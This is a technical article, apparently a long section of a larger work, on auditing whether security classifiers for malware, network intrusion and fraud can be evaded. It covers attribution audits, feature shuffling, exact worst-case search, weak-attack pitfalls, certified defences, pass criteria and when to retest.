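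Attributions are practical because they need only one or a few gradient calculations per app, while simulating an attack can take thousands. Melis and colleagues suggest that designers could use evenness to choose between classifiers. They limit this suggestion to attackers who change a few yes-or-no features, and they did not test whether it works when the attacker does not know the classifier.

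The evenness of attributions, like the evenness of weights, does not depend on which features an attacker can change. A classifier that relied on only one feature, which the attacker cannot change, would have the lowest possible evenness, yet the attacker could not evade it by changing other features.

Other studies have compared attributions with the changes attacks make. In *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, Amich and Eshete (2021) altered inputs to malware and image classifiers and then explained the resulting wrong labels. On average across the models, 45% of the altered inputs had explanations only weakly related to the changes. According to the explanations, 36% of the changes had pushed the score back towards the correct label. Amich and Eshete take this as a sign that the attacks were inefficient, but the explanations could equally have been wrong,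 and their comparison cannot distinguish the two.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues found an even weaker connection in network traffic. The attack had changed LIME's top feature in only 6.4% of cases and SHAP's in none. For protocol-aware LIME, the figure was 15.2%. The attributions also shifted when the attacker altered the input. At a moderate attack strength, SHAP's attributions before and after the attack had a cosine similarity of 0.285, where 1 would mean identical proportions. An audit of unaltered items may therefore reveal little about which features the classifier relies on during an attack.

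In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-based Attribution Fingerprinting*, Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025) use this shift as a defence by flagging traffic with unusual SHAP values. This may help catch attacks, but it does not measure how much a classifier relies on fixed features.

None of these studies tested the audit, which would mean comparing the fixed features' share of attribution with the evasion rate. A researcher could do this by training many versions of a classifier, calculating the share for each and attacking them all in the same way. The versions should differ in how their features interact as well as in their weights, because the audit is most likely to fail when features interact.

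### What an audit can rule out

If a model ignores a feature, revealing that feature never changes the expected interventional score, so every term in the Shapley formula is zero. A non-zero interventional value for a manipulable feature therefore proves that the model uses it, which contradicts the invariance argument's assumption that the score depends only on fixed features. The attacker may still be unable to change the label, because the feature's effect may be too small to bring the score below the threshold. Small values can come from sampling error, so the auditor should repeat the calculation and disregard values that are not consistently different from zero. Conditional values cannot prove that the model uses a feature, because they can be non-zero for features it ignores.

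The audit cannot prove that a model ignores a feature. An attacker can still evade detection by changing a feature whose attribution is zero, as in the third row of the earlier table. A high share of attribution for the fixed features does not guarantee protection either, because an attacker evades detection if they can bring the score below the threshold.

A low share also does not prove that a classifier is easy to evade. Suppose a classifier flags any item that has at least one of ten features, and only one of the ten is fixed. For a malicious item with all ten, the fixed feature gets a tenth of the attribution, but the attacker cannot remove it and so cannot evade detection. A low share is a reason to investigate a classifier, and the manipulable features with the largest attributions are a sensible place to start.

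A more direct approach is to change a feature and look at the new score. For one example with ten features and a model whose score changes at a limited rate, Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that about 20,000 evaluations were enough to detect over 90% of cases where a 5% change in the features could move the score by more than 1%, with no false alarms. Most classifiers can score that many inputs quickly, and the results do not depend on a reference input or on how an attribution method divides the score among the features.

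## Testing reliance by changing features and attacking the model

An attacker wants malicious items to be labelled benign, so the most direct way to test a classifier's reliance on manipulable features is to change those features in malicious items and count how many it still flags. The tester can choose the new values at random, search for the ones that best evade detection, or alter real files and traffic. Each option takes more work than the one before and supports a stronger conclusion. All the tests should use the threshold the classifier will have in operation, because a lower one would hide some of the drop in detection.

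### Shuffling a group of features

To shuffle a group of features, the tester gives each test item the values of another item chosen at random. Moving the whole group together keeps its values consistent with one another. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a model's reliance on the group as

MR = (average error with the group shuffled) / (average error on the original data).

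A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that shuffling doubles the error. The ratio can be very large when a detector makes few errors, so the drop in detection is easier to interpret.

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of malicious and harmless items. A fixed feature a and a manipulable feature b are both 1 for every malicious item and 0 for every harmless one. The table shows the detection rates of four classifiers.

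| The classifier flags an item if | b shuffled | a shuffled | Retrained without b | Worst value of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| b = 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| a = 1 and b = 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| a = 1 or b = 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Shuffling b separates the last two classifiers, which could not be distinguished by feature attributions. Shuffling a, the fixed feature, is less informative. It halves the detection of the classifier that needs both features, which shows that this classifier depends on a, but an attacker can still evade it by changing b. The classifier that needs only one of the two, whichever it is, loses no detection when a is shuffled, yet it is safe. The clearest warning is in the second row, where shuffling a has no effect and shuffling b has a large one.

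A classifier may still be easy to evade even if detection barely falls when the tester shuffles b. Suppose it treats a certain text string as proof that a file is harmless, and 1% of files contain the string. Shuffling gives the string to about 1% of the malicious files, so detection falls by about one percentage point, but an attacker who adds the string escapes every time. A harsher test, which takes no more work, gives each malicious item the manipulable features of a random harmless item. In the earlier example with two noisy features, this cuts detection from 92% to 50%, while ordinary shuffling cuts it only to 71%.

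Shuffling also works poorly when features are correlated. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy forces the model to make predictions about pregnant men, who do not appear in the training data. In their simulation, five features had the same true weight, and two of them had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. With random forests and neural networks, shuffling ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a larger weight. With linear models, it ranked the features correctly. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise* (2026) adds that the shuffling score of a nearly redundant feature need not shrink even as the correlation approaches 1.

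This objection is serious if the aim is to learn which features matter in the world. It is weaker for evasion because, as with attributions, an attacker who changes only b also creates unfamiliar combinations. Conditional shuffling, one of the alternatives Hooker and Mentch recommend, draws new values that fit the item's other features. In the table's example, it would always draw b = a, so the classifier that uses only b would appear not to rely on b.

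### What retraining measures

Another common method is to drop a group of features, retrain and compare the results. Fisher and colleagues point out that this involves two models and does not measure how much either relies on the group. They call the result "algorithm reliance". In the table, retraining without b gives 100% in every row, including the two where the attacker always escapes.

Atif and Ali dropped two, six or nine of 38 network features from a classifier built with XGBoost, a widely used program for building boosted decision trees. The F1 score on the original network stayed at about 0.997 each time, but on a second network the three versions scored 0.05, 0.03 and 0.81. The three versions clearly relied on different signals, but their scores on the original network did not show this.

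Retraining still helps with a design decision, because it shows how much detection the designer would lose by discarding the manipulable features. With the two noisy features, detection falls from 92% to 84%. Fisher and colleagues also propose finding the lowest and highest reliance among all models of a given type that are nearly as accurate as a reference model. If even the lowest reliance on manipulable features is high, every model of that type with similar accuracy depends heavily on them, and the designer needs better fixed features. Fisher and colleagues can calculate this range for linear models and some others, but not yet for neural networks.

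### Searching for the worst values

In the next test, the tester holds the fixed features at their original values and searches for m(x), the lowest score the attacker can reach. The tester then counts the malicious items for which m(x) is at or above the threshold. For some classifiers, the tester can calculate m(x) exactly.

**Linear classifiers.** If the attacker can set each manipulable feature vᵢ anywhere between lᵢ and hᵢ, the lowest score is

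m(x) = (contribution of the fixed features) + Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢhᵢ).

Each feature goes to whichever end of its range lowers the score more.

**Monotone classifiers.** The lowest score comes from setting every manipulable feature to its lowest reachable value, so one evaluation is enough.

For a single decision tree, the tester ignores branches that contradict the fixed features or that the attacker cannot reach, and takes the lowest score among the remaining leaves. Chen, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) that checking a single tree takes time proportional to its size.

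Collections of trees are harder because the trees share features. Suppose one tree adds 2 to the score if a file is below 1 MB and nothing otherwise, and another adds 2 if the file is 1 MB or larger. The total is always 2. Adding up the lowest leaf of each tree gives 0, which no file can reach. Such a sum is a valid lower bound on the score, but it may be far too low.

Integer programming, a method for optimising over yes-or-no choices, gives the exact answer. One variable for each threshold in the trees records whether the feature is above it, and others record which leaf each tree reaches. The constraints require one leaf per tree, ensure that all the leaves are consistent with the same feature values, and keep the fixed features unchanged. The solver then searches for a combination whose total score is below the classifier's threshold. If it proves that none exists, no allowed change can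 get that item past the classifier.

The problem is NP-complete, so the time needed to solve it can grow very quickly with the number of trees. Chen and colleagues' method for calculating lower bounds was hundreds of times faster than integer programming on data from ten sources. In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara and Prezza (2023) instead train a restricted kind of tree ensemble that a computer can check in seconds, with some loss of accuracy. Testers often settle for an approximate search, as *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) notes.

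An approximate search gives only an upper bound on robustness. Each evasion it finds is real under the stated rules, but a failed search may have missed one. If a search finds evasions for 20% of malicious items, robustness is at most 80%. Proving that no evasion exists for 70% of the items would show that robustness is at least 70%.

### An exact test on network traffic

Zaro's November 2026 study applied both kinds of test to a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a standard collection of recorded network traffic. The data contained 1.7 million distinct flows after cleaning. Zaro trained four detectors to separate harmless traffic from six families of attack and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless flows. The experiment used five random splits of the data.

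The simulated attacker could change 42 of the 82 features. Zaro limited each change to a set number of standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. A limit of 0.2 lets the attacker roughly double a typical feature, and a limit of 0.5 lets the attacker multiply it by about five. The attacks included gradient methods, a search that raised or lowered one feature at a time, and a search that tried values on either side of the trees' thresholds. The table gives the lowest detection rate any of these attacks produced. The last column shows detection of attack families that Zaro left out of training one at a time.

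| Detector | No attack | Limit of 0.2 or less | Limit of 0.5 | Unseen attack families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.2% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 90.9% | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 66.7% | 22.8% |

Integer programming confirmed the results for the trees on a sample of up to 200 flows per family in each split. With a limit of 0.5, it proved that at least 98.8% of flows were safe for the random forest and 99.3% for XGBoost. The solver left some flows undecided, so the true figures could be as high as 99.3% for the random forest and 99.7% for XGBoost.

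These proofs hold only for changes to the 42 features within the chosen limits. An attacker can probably influence some of the other 40 features, which the proofs treat as fixed, and could change the 42 by more than fivefold. Zaro suspected that the trees held up because they rely on the fixed features, and shuffling each group would have been a quick check of this. A stronger check would remove the limits and let the 42 features take any possible value, since only the fixed features could then keep the score high.

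Robustness was a poor guide to how well a detector caught new attacks. Robustness scores were 24 to 72 percentage points higher than detection rates on unseen attack families. XGBoost was as robust as the random forest but caught about half as much unseen traffic, and the transformer was more robust than the convolutional network but slightly worse on unseen families. The rank correlation between robustness and detection of unseen families was 0.60, which could easily be chance with only four detectors (p = 0.21). On a second dataset, the gap was 16 to 68 points for the three detectors Zaro tested.

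Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, found a similar mismatch on industrial networks. Two small neural networks lost 88 percentage points of accuracy under attack, while a decision tree lost about 45. The attack test used only 100 items per model, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Yet the tree did worse than both neural networks on one of the two other networks used for testing. A fixed feature can protect against disguised versions of a known attack without helping to detect a new one, so the designer has to test the two separately.

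### Altering the real object

Editing feature values cannot show whether the list of fixed features is right or whether an attacker can fool the feature extractor. To check these, the tester needs realizable attacks, which change actual inputs. One approach is to take evasions that the search found and try to build real inputs with those feature values. Failed attempts suggest that the simulated attacker could make changes that a real attacker cannot.

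Testers can learn even more by starting with items that the search proved safe and changing them in any way that preserves the attack. If the feature list and the extractor are correct, none of these attempts can succeed, so a single success shows that the list or the extractor is wrong. For example, coded spellings in PDFs hid a script from the extractor. For network traffic, testers would send altered attacks to a test server and extract features from the recorded packets. Zaro did not do this but calls it the stronger test.

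### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

A weak attack makes any classifier look robust. In July 2026, Rajhans and Khawarev reported an example with XGBoost, averaging its accuracy over attacks of increasing size, up to 0.3 standard deviations per feature.

| Data | Accuracy without attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing sites | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
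| UNSW-NB15 | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

ZOO changes each feature slightly and measures how the score responds. The score of a tree-based model stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, so the response is usually zero and ZOO has no direction to follow. On the phishing data, giving ZOO ten times as many steps made no difference. HopSkipJump uses only the predicted labels, and Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help, so neither depends on small changes in the score.

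The gap between the columns shows that ZOO was uninformative, but 0.362 is not a realistic estimate of XGBoost's robustness. The attacks could change every feature without keeping the combinations valid. They also seem to have made harmless traffic look malicious, which a real attacker has no reason to do. A random forest's accuracy on UNSW-NB15 fell almost to zero, which would be impossible if only the malicious half had changed.

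Bad settings can also weaken a good attack. On UNSW-NB15, a neural network's average accuracy was 0.713 under an attack that took one large step. An attack that took ten small steps should be stronger, but with a common step size of 0.01 it left accuracy at 0.761. With steps of 0.10, accuracy fell to 0.674. It is therefore sensible to vary the settings, run several kinds of attack, and keep the lowest score that any of them finds for each item.

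Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, add a useful control by comparing their attack with random noise of the same size. They tested TabICL, a pretrained model that takes labelled examples as part of its input, on network traffic from CIC-IDS2017. When the changes were small, the attack fooled the model 35 percentage points more often than noise did. With the largest changes, the difference was 0.6 points. At that size, the model was so sensitive to any change that the attack's high success rate was little evidence of how well the attack chose its changes.

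For XGBoost on the same traffic, the difference between attack and noise reached 38.5 points, so the attack succeeded at least that often, whereas Zaro's XGBoost withstood almost every attack. Nassiri and colleagues let the attacker change every feature, and Zaro allowed changes to only 42, which may explain much of the difference. But the studies also differed in their scaling, the version of the dataset and the amount of training data (2,000 flows in one and more than 100,000 in the other). Attacking a single detector twice, once with each list of features, would isolate the effect of restricting which features the attacker can change.

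### False alarms and impossible inputs

A classifier that flags everything detects every altered attack. Atif and Ali therefore included 15,000 unaltered harmless flows in their evasion test alongside 15,000 altered attacks. RoBERTa, a language model they trained on text descriptions of flows, still detected most attacks and flagged only 0.8% of harmless flows, so its robustness did not come from flagging everything. On a different network, it detected 87% of attacks but also flagged 78% of harmless flows.

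Hakim and colleagues report an even more extreme case, in which a decision tree caught 97.6% of the attacks on a network it had not seen in training. But only 7.2% of its alarms were correct. Attacks made up 7.3% of the traffic, so flagging every flow would have worked just as well.

Atif and Ali's attack also shows how a test can run out of meaning. It moved each malicious flow x towards the average harmless flow μ:

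x′ = (1 − ε)x + εμ.

At attack strength ε = 1, all 15,000 attacks had the same values for the changeable features, so the test was in effect one decision repeated 15,000 times. XGBoost's F1 score was 0 and RoBERTa's was 0.996, and Atif and Ali rightly ignored both. XGBoost's score fell to 0.62 at ε = 0.2 but rose to 0.82 at ε = 0.4. An attacker can choose the strength, so the relevant result is the lowest score at these lower strengths.

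Impossible inputs cause the opposite error, because the test counts evasions that no attacker could carry out, such as a flow whose bytes per second contradict its total bytes and duration. In an exact calculation, allowing such inputs can only lower m(x), so a classifier that passes is still safe, but a failure is inconclusive. The effect on approximate searches is less predictable. When Zaro recalculated derived features after every step, detection under attacks of 0.2 or less rose from 90.9% to 94.3% for the convolutional network and fell from 94.6% to 93.2% for the transformer.

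### Certification by random removal and noise

Some defences come with a guarantee for each input. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, April 2026) proposes one for Windows malware. It divides 2,381 features into groups of about 50. To classify a file, the system makes 50 randomised copies of the file's features, setting some groups to zero in each copy and adding random noise to some of the remaining features, and then takes a majority vote. In the paper's main description, the system sets 20% of the groups to zero and adds noise to 10% of the remaining features.

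The certificate depends on how one-sided the vote is. If p is a cautious lower estimate of the majority's share and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the certified radius is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In Giri and colleagues' example, 90 of 100 copies vote "malicious", p is about 0.78, σ is 0.3, and R is about 0.23. They conclude that the label cannot change if the attacker moves the features by a total distance of less than 0.23, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes.

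The voting classifier classified 99.81% of unaltered files correctly, and an ordinary one 99.75%. When Giri and colleagues disturbed 40% of the feature groups, recall was 99.62% for the voting classifier and 86.97% for the ordinary one. But this disturbance was random and resembled the noise used in training. A tool that rewrites a program's code without changing what it does barely affected either classifier, and the ordinary one still caught 99.80% of the rewritten malware. They did not report an attack that searched for weaknesses in the voting classifier.

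The guarantee has a more basic problem, because the formula for R assumes that every copy adds noise to every feature. Suppose the underlying classifier flags a file if one feature is above 1, and that feature is 1.01. A copy leaves the feature untouched 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9), removes it 20% of the time, and adds noise to it 8% of the time. The classifier flags about 76% of the copies, so with many copies the formula gives a radius of 0.21. But lowering the feature by only 0.02, to 0.99, leaves about 4% of the copies flagged, so the majority vote no longer flags the file.

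Removing groups can support a valid guarantee without noise, but only if each copy keeps few of them. If each copy keeps 20% of the groups, an attacker who alters two groups can affect at most 40% of the votes, which is too few to overturn a unanimous vote. If each copy keeps 80%, altering one group affects 80% of the votes, which is enough to overturn it.

Even a correct bound of either kind may not cover the changes a real attacker can make. Giri and colleagues do not mention rescaling the features. On the original scale, adding one section to a program changes the section count by 1, which is several times the certified radius. Recompiling a program can change most of the groups at once. The bound also treats all features alike, although the attacker can change some freely and others not at all. For a classifier that relies on fixed features, a more relevant guarantee would hold those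 features constant and cover every value the attacker can give the rest.

### A pass criterion

The designer should write down what counts as a pass before running the tests. For example, an online shop might check a million orders a day, about 200 of them from stolen accounts. A thief can change the IP address, browser and time of day. The shop assumes a thief needs a new delivery address and cannot change the account's purchase history.

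The staff can check 1,200 alarms a day, so at most 0.1% of honest orders can trigger one. A stolen account costs the thief $5, and a successful order brings in $12. The thief loses money on average if the shop stops more than 58% of attempts, since 0.42 × $12 is about $5. The shop requires 70% to leave a margin for error. It then tests three classifiers on 100,000 honest orders and 1,000 fraudulent ones.

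| Measure | Requirement | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest orders flagged | At most 0.1%, allowing for chance | 80 | 60 | 2,000 |
| Fraud flagged without evasion | None | 930 | 985 | 990 |
| Fraud proven to stay flagged | At least 70%, allowing for chance | 760 | 310 | 970 |
| Result | | Continues | Fails | Fails |

B is better than A on ordinary fraud but fails once thieves adapt. C is very robust but would produce about 20,000 false alarms a day. For A, the solver found evasions for 150 of the 930 detected frauds and ran out of time on another 20, which the shop also counts as evasions. With 95% confidence, A's actual false alarm rate is below 0.097%, and the share of fraud that stays flagged is above 73.8%.

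Next, a team tests A by repeating 200 of the 760 proven cases on a copy of the shop, using any method that still obtains goods of the same value. A passes only if none of the attempts evades it. If the team gets an order through by buying a gift card, which needs no delivery address, A fails despite its good earlier results, because the shop's list of fixed features was wrong. If all 200 attempts fail, the evasion rate for such attempts is probably below 1.5%. At a rate of 1.5%, the 73.8% would fall to about 72.7%, still above the required minimum.

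### When to test again

A pass applies to one trained model, one threshold and one list of fixed features. Several events call for a new test:

- **Retraining.** Across Zaro's five training runs, the convolutional network's detection under the same strong attack ranged from 7.1% to 31.5%.
- **A rise in false alarms.** Zaro set thresholds for a 1% false alarm rate on earlier traffic, and the rate was 1.4–1.6% on later traffic from the same recordings. Raising the threshold to compensate also makes evasion easier.
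- **A new version of the feature extractor**, or of any outside service that supplies a fixed feature.
- **A move to another network or group of customers.** Hakim and colleagues' detectors had F1 scores of about 0.97 on their original network and 0.09–0.28 on two others.
- **A new way to carry out the attack**, or a fall in the price of changing a feature.

Some of these tests take little work to repeat. If the tester has stored m(x) for every item, testing a new threshold requires only a recount. A new model requires another search, and a new attack method requires going back to real files, traffic or orders.
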